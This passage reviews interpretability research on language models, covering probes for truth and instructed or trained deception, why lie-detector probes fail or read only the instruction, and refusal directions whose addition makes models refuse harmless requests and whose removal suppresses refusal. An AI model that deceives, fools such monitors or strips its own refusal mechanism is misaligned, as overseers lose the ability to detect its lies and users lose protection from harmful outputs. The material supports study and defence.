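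Long and colleagues probed Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B at the last token before the reply. They trained a separate probe for each layer and each prompt, using the answer the prompt called for as the label, whether or not the model gave it. The table shows average accuracy for a probe along the general truth direction.

| Model | Layer | Relative depth | Truthful prompt | Deceptive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
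| Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) | 8 | 0.25 | 53% | 52% |
| | 14 | 0.44 | 78% | 79% |
| | 16 | 0.50 | 83% | 79% |
| | 32 | 1.00 | 82% | 78% |
| Gemma-2-9B (42 layers) | 14 | 0.33 | 54% | 53% |
| | 21 | 0.50 | 83% | 84% |
| | 24 | 0.57 | 85% | 87% |
| | 32 | 0.76 | 86% | 75% |

The paper reports peaks at about layer 14 in Llama and layer 21 in Gemma. In these averages, a plateau starts near those layers, and the highest values come one to five layers later.

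Long and colleagues infer that the models act on the instruction by mid-depth, and that later layers then change the output word without erasing the fact, but they acknowledge that they ran no causal test. The probe curves are also weaker evidence for this inference than they look, because the required answer under any one prompt is either the truth value or its exact reverse. A probe that detected only truth would therefore predict the required answer just as well.

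Their other measurement, which does involve the instruction, used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a learned dictionary of many thousands. In Llama, the average features under the truthful and deceptive prompts diverged sharply between layers 10 and 16, while those under the truthful and neutral prompts stayed almost the same (cosine above 0.95). So the deceptive prompt changes the activations by mid-depth, but part of the change may only reflect the instruction to lie.

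### Truth, answer and instruction

A probe in this setting could be detecting whether the statement is true, what the model will say, or whether the prompt told it to lie.

| Statement | Told to lie? | True? | Required answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | No | Yes | "True" |
| Paris is in Italy. | No | No | "False" |
| Paris is in France. | Yes | Yes | "False" |
| Paris is in Italy. | Yes | No | "True" |

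Across the four rows, knowing the value in one of the last three columns doesn't help predict the value in another. No weighted sum of truth and instruction gives the answer, so a linear probe that predicts the answer in all four rows must use something the model has computed from both.

The algebra for plain and negated statements also applies to difference-of-means truth directions computed under an honest prompt and a lying prompt. Half their sum separates true from false statements under either prompt, and half their difference separates cases where the required answer is "True" from those where it is "False". The cosine similarity between the two directions is therefore near 1 when the model represents only truth, 0 when the truth and answer components are equally long, and near −1 when the answer component is much longer.

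In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) measured this cosine in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using only the trials where the model followed its instruction. The honest and lying directions were roughly parallel until about layer 9 of 32 (depth 0.28), orthogonal in the middle layers and nearly opposite by the later ones. The pattern held across many of the 156 wordings of the instruction to lie. This is better evidence than the probe curves provide that the model starts acting on the instruction before mid-depth. A cosine near −1 means only that the answer component is much longer than the truth component, which may still be present.

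Yang and colleagues also found some causal evidence by copying the average outputs of single attention heads from lying runs into honest ones. A handful of heads in the middle layers moved the answer towards the lie, and copying them together also reproduced much of the rotation. The same number of random heads had almost no effect. The researchers conclude that the rotation and the lie have a common cause, but don't claim that one produces the other. Lying on instruction may also share attention heads with other kinds of falsehood. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) ranked heads by how strongly they write to the residual stream when a model lies on instruction and when it agrees with a user's false claim. The two rankings correlated at 0.73 to 0.93 across seven models.

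Yang and colleagues could also separate the instruction from its outcome, because the model sometimes failed to lie when told to. These failed lies resembled successful lies along a direction for "told to lie" and honest answers along a direction for "lied successfully". A classifier using these two directions and the truth direction across all layers distinguished honest answers, successful lies and failed lies with 90% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing. Its accuracy was 77% on unfamiliar wordings of the prompt.

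### Which features drive the answer

*Decodability is Not Causality*, from September 2026, splits the general truth direction at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct (relative depth 0.48) into the 16,384 features of a sparse autoencoder, using Long and colleagues' deceptive prompt. The direction separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98, but the model gave the wrong answer, as instructed, only about 60% of the time. The direction therefore can't have been tracking mainly the answer the model was about to give.

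The researchers ranked the features by how closely each aligned with the probe's direction, and separately by how much a small change in each would shift the model's preference for "True" over "False". The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features, though chance would give fewer than one. The researchers then removed sets of 16 features and counted how many answers changed.

| What they removed | Answers changed | Relative shift in probe's reading |
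|---|---|---|
| 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| 16 features the answer is most sensitive to | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| 16 features high in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| 16 features chosen by alignment and activity | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| 16 random features | 0.8% | 0.00 |
| The whole probe direction | 18.1% | – |

So the features with the most weight in the probe are mostly not the ones that drive the answer. But the probe direction as a whole does affect the answer, and the fourth row shows that the probe can help find the features responsible when they are ranked by how strongly they fire as well as by probe weight.

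Removing the shared features didn't make the model honest. In a run of 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and 4 changed the other way, and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The model had answered "True" to 710 of the 800 before the edit, so much of what the experiment measured was a general tendency to answer "True". The result comes from only one layer of one model.

A second attempt, on a probe for cheating in code written by Qwen3-8B, failed a preliminary check. The autoencoder's reconstruction preserved only 26% of the probe's signal, and removing features barely changed the probe's predictions on the original activations. The researchers treat this case as a warning against drawing causal conclusions from features that don't carry the probe's signal.

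### Truth probes trained on honest answers

A monitor's developers may have only honest examples to train on. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (September 2026) tested what a probe learns from such examples. In the main task, the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. The model is supposed to tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers in a letter code that changes on every trial, so no letter always stands for the same answer. The "compliant contexts" in the paper's subtitle are the ally trials, where the model is supposed to answer truthfully.

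Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma-2-9B until it deceived rivals every time. At the final layer, a truth probe fitted only on ally trials scored an AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials, averaged over three training runs. A probe fitted on both ally and rival trials scored 1.000 on the same activations, and this held from layer 4 to layer 42. The first probe had learned the required answer, which matches the truth on every ally trial and reverses it on every rival trial. Jayabahu calls this "perfect aliasing". The comparison shows that the truth was still readable despite the first probe's low score. It doesn't show that mixing the contexts accounts for the whole improvement, because the second probe also had about twice as many examples.

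The ally-trained probe did detect truth at shallower layers. In Gemma, it worked through layer 16 and was reversed by layer 27 in the most finely measured run. In a similarly trained Llama-3.1-8B, the probe was perfect at layers 10–13 and completely reversed at layers 18–21. Layers 14 and 21, which Long and colleagues single out, therefore come shortly before the point where a probe fitted on honest answers switches from tracking truth to tracking the chosen answer.

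The prompt states the bit, so the successful probe might only be reading a copy of it. Jayabahu therefore tried a version in which the model had to infer the bit by comparing two quantities. In a Gemma-2-9B instructed to deceive rivals, the mixed probe was at chance through layer 16 and perfect from layer 24 (depth 0.57). Both the larger quantity and the direction of the rule were readable at layers 8 and 16, so the delay fits the results for arithmetic, where computed truth also emerges late. But this model deceived rivals on only 55% of trials, and three attempts to train reliable deception about an inferred bit failed.

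The mixed probe can find the truth in the model's activations, but this doesn't show that the model uses it. In the stated-bit task, Jayabahu removed one or more directions from the reward-trained Gemma, then fitted a new probe to check that the bit was gone. A probe score of 0.5 would mean that nothing was left, though shuffled labels gave scores up to about 0.58 by chance.

| Directions removed | Bit still readable at layer 24 (0.57) | Bit still readable at layer 32 (0.76) |
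|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.939 | 0.600 |
| 4 | 0.913 | 0.591 |
| 8 | 0.997 | 0.608 |

The model kept answering allies truthfully at least 99.8% of the time. Some of the bit survived every removal attempt, so we can't conclude from this that the model doesn't need the bit at that layer. Jayabahu calls the ablation result "uninterpretable rather than negative". The ablation removed much more of the bit at layer 32 than at layer 24, which is evidence of how widely the bit is spread at each depth, but not of where the model uses it.

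Steering gave clearer results. In the instructed Gemma at layer 32, when the bit was 1, adding the ally-trained direction produced truthful answers to rivals between 16% and 93% of the time, depending on the strength. The mixed direction was far better for detecting truth, but steering with it moved that share only between 37% and 52%. At layers 8 and 16 the two directions were almost identical and had similar effects, and at layer 40 neither had much effect. When the bit was 0, steering almost never produced a truthful answer, so the ally-trained direction may simply push the model toward one answer.

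### What a lie detector at one layer can claim

Many lie detectors are trained on pairs of honest and deceptive prompts. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) uses pairs in which only the prompt differs and the reply is the same. Its probes read layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, and it concludes that they detect intent rather than content. It is safer to say that they detect an instruction to lie. Jayabahu trained similar probes on four wordings of the instruction and tested them on a fifth. At layers 24 and 32 of Gemma, the probes detected the instruction with an AUROC of at least 0.974, but at layer 8 the score for one wording without negations was 0.404. The probes didn't reliably show whether the model had obeyed. At the final layer, only two tests had enough disobedient answers to score, and their AUROCs were 0.607, above chance, and 0.080, far below it.

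Better training data removes this shortcut. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) describes DolusChat, a dataset in which truthful and dishonest replies follow the same prompt, so a probe can't identify the lie from the prompt alone. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained probes at two depths of Mistral-Small-3.1-24B on data that included 1,000 DolusChat examples, then tested them on other kinds of lie. These are the AUROCs for a logistic regression probe.

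| Lie | 20% of depth | 66% of depth |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming a false identity, such as being human | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Choosing a wrong answer to a hazardous question | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| Denying knowledge of how to do a hazardous task | 0.14 | 0.13 |

The better depth depends on the kind of lie, and in the last row the probe ranks lies as more honest than honest answers at both depths. Probes trained on each kind of lie, reading the model's activations after a follow-up question about deception, scored between 0.75 and 1.00, so the lies were detectable in principle. Moustafa and colleagues tested only two depths in one model, so they can't say where the best layer for each lie is, but their results show that a layer chosen on one kind of lie can't be assumed to suit the others.

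A detector at one layer therefore shows only that the property it was trained on is readable there, in situations like those in its training data. A low truth score doesn't prove that the model has lost the truth, and a high deception score doesn't prove that the answer is false. Depth also limits what one detector can show, because a lie is a mismatch between what the model represents as true and what it says. An early-layer probe may read the truth before the model has settled on an answer, while a late-layer probe may read only the answer. Where answers are as simple as "True" or "False", comparing an earlier truth reading with the model's actual output would be a more direct test than either probe alone. Another option is to probe several depths at once, as *Telling FIBS* (2026) does at six layers between 30% and 90% of depth.

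## Refusal: one direction, found at very different depths in different models

Instruct models usually refuse harmful requests with a few stock phrases, such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) studied 13 open-weight instruct models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, and reported that a single direction in the residual stream of each controls much of this behaviour. Most later work on refusal builds on the paper's method.

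They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and computed the difference-of-means direction at every layer. They read the activations at the template tokens that close the user's turn and open the model's reply. Like the full stops in the truth experiments, these tokens are the same for every request, so their activations differ between requests only because attention carries information from the instruction to them.

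Adding the direction to the residual stream made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list three benefits of yoga on the grounds that the information could be "dangerous and potentially harmful". Removing the direction suppressed refusal.

The "refusal direction" is named for what it does, but what it represents is less certain. The harmful instructions in the training set were also the ones the models refused, so the contrast can't separate recognising harm from deciding to refuse. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that the direction may represent "harm" or "danger" instead, and later work found a separate harmfulness direction.

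### The source layer in 13 models

Every combination of layer and template token gave one candidate direction, and Arditi and colleagues chose one per model using 64 further instructions. To avoid generating full replies, they scored only the first token:

refusal score = log(P / (1 − P))

Here P is the total probability of the tokens that usually open that model's refusals, such as "I". A score of 0 means that P is 50%. From the candidates in the first 80% of layers, the search kept those that raised the average score on harmless requests above 0 when added and left the model's predictions on harmless requests almost unchanged when removed. It then picked the one with the strongest control over refusal of harmful requests.

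| Model | Source layer / total layers | Relative depth | Score on harmless requests after adding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 70B | 21/80 | 0.26 | 5.2 |
| Llama-3 70B | 25/80 | 0.31 | 0.1 |
| Llama-3 8B | 12/32 | 0.38 | 7.7 |
| Llama-2 7B | 14/32 | 0.44 | 5.9 |
| Gemma 7B | 14/28 | 0.50 | 6.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 17/32 | 0.53 | 1.1 |
| Gemma 2B | 10/18 | 0.56 | 6.7 |
| Qwen 14B | 23/40 | 0.58 | 1.6 |
| Yi 34B | 37/60 | 0.62 | 1.9 |
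| Qwen 1.8B | 15/24 | 0.63 | 1.6 |
| Yi 6B | 20/32 | 0.63 | 2.0 |
| Llama-2 13B | 26/40 | 0.65 | 2.8 |
| Qwen 72B | 62/80 | 0.78 | 1.9 |

The median depth is 0.56, but depths vary too much for it to be a good guess for a new model. Size doesn't explain the spread, since the three largest models are at 0.26, 0.31 and 0.78. Model family explains some of it. Both Yi models are near 0.62 and both Llama-3 models are below 0.4, but the three Llama-2 models range from 0.26 to 0.65.

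The table contains no very late layers partly because the search excluded the last fifth of every model. Arditi and colleagues excluded these layers because directions near the output can just make particular words, such as "I" or "As", more or less likely, and they were looking for a more abstract feature. The rule was sensible for their purpose, but it means the table can't show that the last fifth is unimportant for refusal. Qwen 72B's source layer is the second-deepest that the rule allowed, so an unrestricted search might have chosen a deeper layer.

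*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes a direction at layer 28 of Qwen3-1.7B, the end of the network, that separates "I don't know" replies from wrong answers. When projected onto the vocabulary, it matches the words that open a refusal, so it is the kind of direction the exclusion rule is meant to screen out. The paper treats this kind of refusal as distinct from safety refusal and doesn't test whether the two directions coincide.

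*Refusal Steering* (2025), which studies refusals on sensitive topics, is a more direct challenge. Its best layer in Qwen3-Next-80B is 42 of 48 (relative depth 0.88). The ten largest entries of its steering vector make up only 1.9% of the vector's total magnitude, which the paper presents as evidence against a single direction. But a vector with thousands of similar-sized entries is still one direction.

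### Where a direction comes from and where it acts

Researchers compute a direction at its source layer but may apply it elsewhere. Arditi and colleagues added the direction only at the source layer, but tested removing it across the whole network. They ranked candidate directions mainly by the effect of removal, so the source layer isn't necessarily the best place to add the direction. In Llama-3 70B, the chosen direction barely met the condition for adding. Its score of 0.126 corresponds to a probability of about 53% that the response opens with a refusal.

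In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) used layer 16 of 32 in Llama-3 8B for adding a refusal direction and layer 12 for removing it. In Gemma-2-9B (42 layers), they steered with refusal features at layers 9, 20 and 31. Steering worked at all three layers, with smaller strengths needed at deeper ones, and refusal of harmful and harmless requests rose together in much the same way at each.

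Successful steering at one layer therefore shows that later layers respond to the direction, but not that the decision to refuse occurs at that layer. This also explains how researchers can steer refusal without searching for the best layer. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) takes refusal directions at fixed depths of 36%, 62.5% and 75%, and adds refusal at 36%. In 11 of Arditi and colleagues' 13 models, the source layer is deeper than that.

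### Choosing a layer without refusal words

Scoring the first token has an obvious weakness: "I can do that!" begins like a refusal, and "Here's why I cannot help" doesn't. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *COSMIC*, replaced the word list with a comparison of activations. Their method first finds the 10% of layers where harmful and harmless requests produce the least similar activations. It then adds each candidate direction while the model processes harmless requests, and computes

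cos(ā₊, b̄)

Here ā₊ is the average activation on harmless requests with the direction added, and b̄ is the average on harmful requests with no edit, both taken from the selected layers. A high value means the direction makes the model process a harmless request much as it would a harmful one. A second score measures the opposite change, and the method picks the candidate with the highest sum of the two scores.

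The table compares the layers chosen using refusal words with those chosen using COSMIC, both for ordinary steering. The last column uses COSMIC with affine steering, which acts at a single layer and accounts for how much of the direction harmless requests already contain.

| Model (total layers) | Refusal words | COSMIC | COSMIC, affine steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B (80) | 25 (0.31) | 25 (0.31) | 32 (0.40) |
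| Llama-3.1-8B (32) | 11 (0.34) | 10 (0.31) | 14 (0.44) |
| Llama-3-8B (32) | 12 (0.38) | 11 (0.34) | 12 (0.38) |
| Qwen2.5-72B (80) | 50 (0.63) | 49 (0.61) | 57 (0.71) |
| Qwen2.5-7B (28) | 15 (0.54) | 15 (0.54) | 19 (0.68) |
| Gemma-2-27B (46) | none found | 0 (0.00) | 21 (0.46) |
| Gemma-2-9B (42) | 23 (0.55) | 23 (0.55) | 24 (0.57) |
| Gemma-7B (28) | 14 (0.50) | 14 (0.50) | 18 (0.64) |

In the seven models where both methods found a direction, they chose layers at most one apart. This is good evidence that the differences between models are real and don't come from the list of refusal words. But with affine steering, COSMIC chose a deeper layer in every model, by one to eight layers in those seven. The "refusal layer" therefore depends on the steering technique as well as the model.

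The choice of direction clearly failed for Gemma-2-27B. The chosen direction came from layer 0, the input to the first layer, where the template tokens don't yet carry any information about the request. Steering with it made the model refuse only about 2% of harmless requests, while affine steering at layer 21 made it refuse about three-quarters of them.

COSMIC is most useful when the output can't guide the selection. When Siu and colleagues told six models to refuse everything during the selection step, a word-based method had nothing to compare, but COSMIC still chose the same layer and token as before in 10 of 12 cases. It offers no independent evidence about very late layers because it also excludes the last fifth of layers. It discards some shallower candidates as well. In Llama-3.1-70B, the scores at four template tokens peaked between layers 25 and 35, but the score at the last token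 rose sharply after that. Siu and colleagues treat this rise as a side effect of the last token's closeness to the reply.

### Two components in Gemma-2-9B

Both methods assume that each model has one refusal direction. In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, Khindkar and Povarova (2026) looked for separate components in Gemma-2-9B's refusals. The harmful-content component separates harmful requests from neutral questions, and the self-reference component separates questions about the model itself, such as "What is your system prompt?", from the same neutral questions. At layer 20 of 42, the two have a cosine similarity of 0.25. A direction computed with Arditi and colleagues' method has a similarity of 0.68 with the harmful-content component and 0.24 with the self-reference component, so it mostly represents the first.

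To compare depths, Khindkar and Povarova disabled sparse-autoencoder features associated with each component at three layers. A language model then rated the replies for compliance from 0 to 5, and the table gives the average increase in that rating.

| Layer (relative depth) | Harmful-content component, harmful requests | Self-reference component, self-reference requests | Harmful-content component, self-reference requests |
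|---|---|---|---|
| 9 (0.21) | 0.05 | 0.35 | – |
| 20 (0.48) | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 31 (0.74) | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.65 |

The harmful-content component has almost no effect at layer 9 and a clear one at layer 20, where the 95% interval is 0.30 to 1.50. The study tested no layers in between, so the effect could begin anywhere from layer 10 to layer 20. The self-reference component appears to matter from layer 9, but this is much less certain because its interval at layer 20 includes zero (−0.15 to 0.55) and each category had only 10 to 20 test prompts. Disabling the self-reference component mostly turned formal refusals into evasive replies, a change that barely affects a compliance rating.

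By layer 31, the features seem to concern the wording of a refusal. The strongest harmful-content features at layer 9 respond to procedures, such as step-by-step guides and chemical reactions, while those at layer 31 respond to apologies and safety warnings. Disabling the layer 31 features often changed "I cannot provide instructions" into "This is a dangerous request". It also affected responses to self-reference requests, which would be expected if both kinds of refusal use the same late-layer mechanism for wording.

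Steering at layer 20, not just layer 31, can also change the wording. Khindkar and Povarova added the harmful-content direction at layer 20 while the model answered questions about itself. The model still refused, but its use of words and phrases about safety rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens. Random directions of the same size gave rates of 1.13–2.16. When asked to reveal its safety guidelines, the model stopped introducing itself as Gemma and said it couldn't give out information that might harm others. The count includes stock phrases such as "I cannot provide", so part of the rise comes from refusals becoming more formulaic. Adding the self-reference direction to harmful requests changed the wording much less.

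So layer 20 can influence how the model refuses as well as whether it does, and layer 31 is closer to the words the model produces. Steering at layer 31 with a strength of 1.5 produced only broken text, while steering at layer 20 with a strength of 2 did not. This is compatible with Joad and colleagues' successful steering at layer 31, since they found that deeper layers need smaller strengths.

### One depth or several

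The case for a single depth is that one direction from one layer is enough to induce refusal in many models, and that two quite different selection methods agree on the layer. Joad and colleagues add some support with the directions they computed for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, incomplete questions and requests the model lacks the ability to fulfil. Most pairs of directions had cosine similarities of only 0.4–0.6, yet at high strength each direction made Gemma-2-9B refuse around 90% or more of the harmless test requests. The directions differed more in the kind of refusal they produced than in how often they caused it. Steering with the direction for unsupported requests gave replies about the model's limitations, while the direction for inappropriate topics gave replies about safety.

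These results show that many directions can trigger refusal, but they don't show that refusal has only one part. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found cones of refusal directions, with up to five dimensions, in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models. A cone here is the set of all combinations of a few basis directions with no negative weights, and every direction in it strengthens refusal. A search that returns one direction and one layer will therefore make refusal look simpler than it is.

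Joad and colleagues also looked for a shared core of refusal features at three depths of Gemma-2-9B. They listed the 1,000 features most associated with each of 11 kinds of refusal, and found that 878 features appeared on all 11 lists at layer 9, 893 at layer 20 and 882 at layer 31. This suggests that the core is about the same size at all three depths, but the overlap may be inflated. Only about 91 features are active at a typical token at layer 20, so much of each list could consist of features that almost never fire and are tied near zero.

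Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, propose that models commit to refusing before they specify the reason, an order they call "commit-then-specify". They compared refusals due to missing knowledge with refusals due to harm, using 213 sets of closely matched prompts. In Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and a further-trained version of each, the two refusal directions were most alike at 25–50% of depth, with cosine similarities of 0.70–0.79. A direction specific to knowledge refusals stayed near zero for most of the network and separated the two kinds only in the final layers. In the logit lens, the shared direction at the last layer of the further-trained Llama gives high scores to "sorry" and "regret", while the difference between the two kinds separates words such as "presently" from words such as "illegal" and "privacy".

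The late separation is probably less sudden than it looks. Son and colleagues measured it without correcting for the larger activations in late layers. By mid-depth, part of each direction was already specific to its kind of refusal. A probe trained on safety refusals classified knowledge refusals with 80–86% accuracy, while a probe trained on knowledge refusals classified safety refusals with 58–63% accuracy. This gap was present from the early layers.

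The "commit-then-specify" account also fits poorly with the two-component study, even though both include Gemma-2-9B. Son and colleagues describe a shared decision that later acquires specific grounds, whereas Khindkar and Povarova find components that act separately at first and overlap at layer 31. The difference may come from the kinds of refusal they studied, since not knowing an answer differs from declining to reveal a system prompt. Son and colleagues tested far more prompts and models, but their evidence about order comes from reading activations, while Khindkar and Povarova intervened at each depth they compared.

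On balance, the evidence suggests that refusal has several parts at several depths, which overlap enough for one direction to control them together. The order of those parts is still unknown because neither study intervened at every layer for each kind of refusal.

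## From recognising harm to writing a refusal

The comparison that Arditi and colleagues used to find the refusal direction doesn't separate harm from refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) separated the two by also studying harmful requests that the models answered and harmless requests that they refused.

### Two token positions

Zhao and colleagues read the residual stream of instruct models, including Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2, at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which belongs to the chat template. Both positions can attend to the whole instruction, so the same information can reach either. The researchers suspected that the template tokens matter because removing them often made models stop refusing the same harmful prompts.

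At each token, they formed one cluster from harmful requests the model refused and another from harmless requests it answered. They then checked which cluster the model's mistakes were closer to.

| Request | Closer cluster at the last instruction token | Closer cluster at the last prompt token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but the model answered | Harmful, refused | Harmless, answered |
| Harmless, but the model refused | Harmless, answered | Harmful, refused |

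Activations at the end of the instruction therefore group by harmfulness, and those at the end of the prompt group by whether the model is about to refuse. A probe at one layer can give opposite readings of the same request at two tokens a few positions apart, so a layer number means little without a token position. Zhao and colleagues also tested the other template tokens and the tokens just before the end of the instruction, averaging over the middle layers. The last instruction token was the only one at which wrongly accepted and wrongly refused requests both grouped by their actual harmfulness in every model.

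A weakness of that token is that it varies between requests, unlike the template tokens, because instructions can end in a full stop, a question mark or a word. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that in 71 of 75 training runs, the identity of the final token explained the readings along a harmfulness direction at that position. The readings still held some other information, because those from models trained on the same recipe correlated at 0.74 after the researchers subtracted the average for each final token. Anyone who trains a harmfulness probe at this position should still balance how the harmful and harmless examples end.

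### The reply-inversion test

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge another possible explanation for the clusters at the last prompt token. The model may have misjudged how harmful the request was, in which case the activations there could still represent harmfulness, but incorrectly. Ordinary steering can't show which explanation is right, because models refuse harmless requests when either the harmfulness direction from the last instruction token or the refusal direction from the last prompt token is added. This happens even though the two directions have a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2.

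The researchers therefore designed a prompt in which the word for recognising harm differs from the word for refusing. It describes a user's request, asks whether the request could cause harm, and tells the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. The table shows the typical answers.

| User wants to | No steering | With the harmfulness direction | With the refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
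| Make a cake | "No" | "Certainly" (added) | "No" |
| Make a bomb | "Certainly" | "No" (subtracted) | "No" |

Adding the refusal direction pushes the answer towards "No" in both rows. If it represented harm, it would push the answer about the cake towards "Certainly". Adding the harmfulness direction produces refusals in ordinary prompts but "Certainly" for the cake question, so it can't simply be promoting one set of words. This is strong evidence that the two directions do different things.

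It is weaker evidence that the refusal direction represents a decision to refuse. In a discussion of the paper, a reader objected that answering "No" isn't the same as declining to answer. The researchers agreed that the direction may work shallowly, by eliciting words that models use in refusals. They expected mixed results if the prompt didn't require a one-word answer.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, found a similar separation by ablation. Removing the refusal direction from OLMo-3-7B-Instruct cut its refusal rate on the test prompts from 25% to zero, but its score for judging whether actions were right or wrong barely changed (0.73 against 0.75).

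### Latent Guard

Zhao and colleagues used the harmfulness clusters to build a detector called Latent Guard, which flags a request when its activations lie closer to the harmful cluster. They compared it with Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model that Meta trained to classify unsafe content. Jailbreaks are prompts written to make a model answer requests it would normally refuse. On jailbreaks that use persuasion, Latent Guard classified 75% correctly with Qwen2's activations, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard. Zhao and colleagues describe the two as comparable on the other kinds of jailbreak, with Latent Guard sometimes ahead. Latent Guard also did well on harmless requests that the model wrongly refused.

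The detector needs no second model, and it kept working after the researchers fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions, an attack that requires access to the weights. Refusals disappeared, but the harmfulness signal barely changed. However, harmfulness directions varied more across risk categories than refusal directions did, so a detector fitted to some categories may miss harm in others.

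### Attention and MLP updates in 18 pairs of models

In a later study, *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) examined the attention and MLP parts of each layer separately. They tested 18 pairs of base and instruct models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, on 100 harmful prompts, each matched with a harmless prompt of similar structure. They measured the instruct models at the token from which the model predicts the first word of its reply, and the base models at the last input token.

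Recognition was measured with linear probes trained on each attention update and each MLP update, using 70 pairs of prompts for training and 30 for testing. Averaged over layers, probes on attention updates had a higher AUROC than probes on MLP updates in all 36 models, with the widest gap in early layers. Probes on the residual stream before and after each update showed that early attention updates made harmful and harmless prompts easier to separate, while MLP updates changed little or made separation slightly worse.

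This result follows partly from where they measured. Attention brings all information about the request to a template token, so the first gain in separability there has to come from attention. MLPs at the instruction's tokens could have already computed that the request was harmful, leaving attention to copy the result. Zhao and colleagues' clusters at the last instruction token are compatible with this. The probes therefore show that attention delivers information about harm to the end of the prompt, but not that attention computes it.

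To measure refusal, Weng and colleagues applied the logit lens before and after each update. Their evidence score for a residual stream vector h is equivalent to

E(h) = log(R / C)

Here R is the total logit-lens probability of eight words or word forms that open refusals, such as "Sorry" and "cannot", and C is the total for eight that open compliant replies, such as "Sure" and "Here". The refusal writing score is the change in E that an update causes:

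attention: E(hₗ + aₗ) − E(hₗ)

MLP: E(hₗ + aₗ + mₗ) − E(hₗ + aₗ)

If an MLP update raises the probability of the refusal words from 1% to 10% and leaves that of the compliance words unchanged, it scores log 10, about 2.3. An update could favour refusal words on every prompt, so the researchers subtracted the average score on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones. This difference, summed over layers, was larger for MLP updates than for attention updates in all 18 instruct models, and the largest contributions came near the end of the network.

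### What post-training changes

Post-training, which turns a base model into an instruct model, increased MLP refusal writing in all 18 pairs but didn't make the probes systematically more accurate. The table gives the other changes in writing.

| Measure | Base | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Final quarter's share of positive MLP writing (median) | 23% | 64% |
| Negative writing relative to positive, MLP | 0.78 | 0.32 |
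| Negative writing relative to positive, attention | 1.66 | 1.20 |
| Writing on refusal words relative to unrelated words, MLP | 1.10 | 4.20 |
| Writing on refusal words relative to unrelated words, attention | 0.77 | 1.63 |

Base models spread their positive writing about evenly across the layers, with roughly a quarter of it coming from the final quarter. They affect refusal words hardly more than unrelated ones. In instruct models, MLP updates specifically favour refusal words, and fewer of the updates cancel each other out.

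Other studies also show that base models already separate harmful from harmless requests. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, found the two linearly separable in 12 models, including base versions. Reblitz-Richardson used the published intermediate versions of OLMo-3-7B to follow a refusal direction through training. The instruct model's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with the direction computed the same way in the base model, about twice what a matched random direction would give. Post-training therefore built most of the refusal direction anew.

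Post-training may also change how the model uses its representation of harmfulness. *harmfulness directions in olmo* reports that harmfulness directions from late pretraining steer the instruct model modestly, much less than directions from any stage of post-training. Reblitz-Richardson found that fine-tuning rotated OLMo-3's moral directions by about 40 degrees. If the harmfulness direction rotates too, the base model's direction would no longer closely match the instruct model's.

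The rise from 23% to 64% is less well established than the increase in total writing, because the instruct models received their chat templates and the base models didn't. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of training with the effect of format. Weng and colleagues repeated the comparison on six pairs of models, using identical plain text and the same token position.

| Pair | Summed MLP writing, base → instruct | Final quarter's share, base → instruct |
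|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.1 → 6.2 | 25% → 23% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.9 → 14.7 | 72% → 79% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.7 → 1.1 | 33% → 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.7 → 4.7 | 50% → 43% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 1.0 → 5.6 | 21% → 61% |
| Gemma-4-12B | −1.7 → 7.8 | 20% → 15% |

Total writing rose in all six pairs, but the final quarter's share rose in only two. People don't normally give instruct models plain text, so the 64% may still describe these models in ordinary use, but it can't be attributed to post-training alone.

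### Reasoning models

Weng and colleagues tested six Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models that can write out their reasoning before they answer. They took measurements at the start of the reasoning, 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through it, and just before the visible answer. Harmfulness stayed readable throughout, though less clearly in the middle of the reasoning. MLP refusal writing remained weak at all three points inside the reasoning, then jumped to a median of 16.76 at the start of the answer. The scale is logarithmic, so 16.76 means multiplying the odds of a refusal word by about 19 million. With reasoning switched off, the median at the same point was 13.94.

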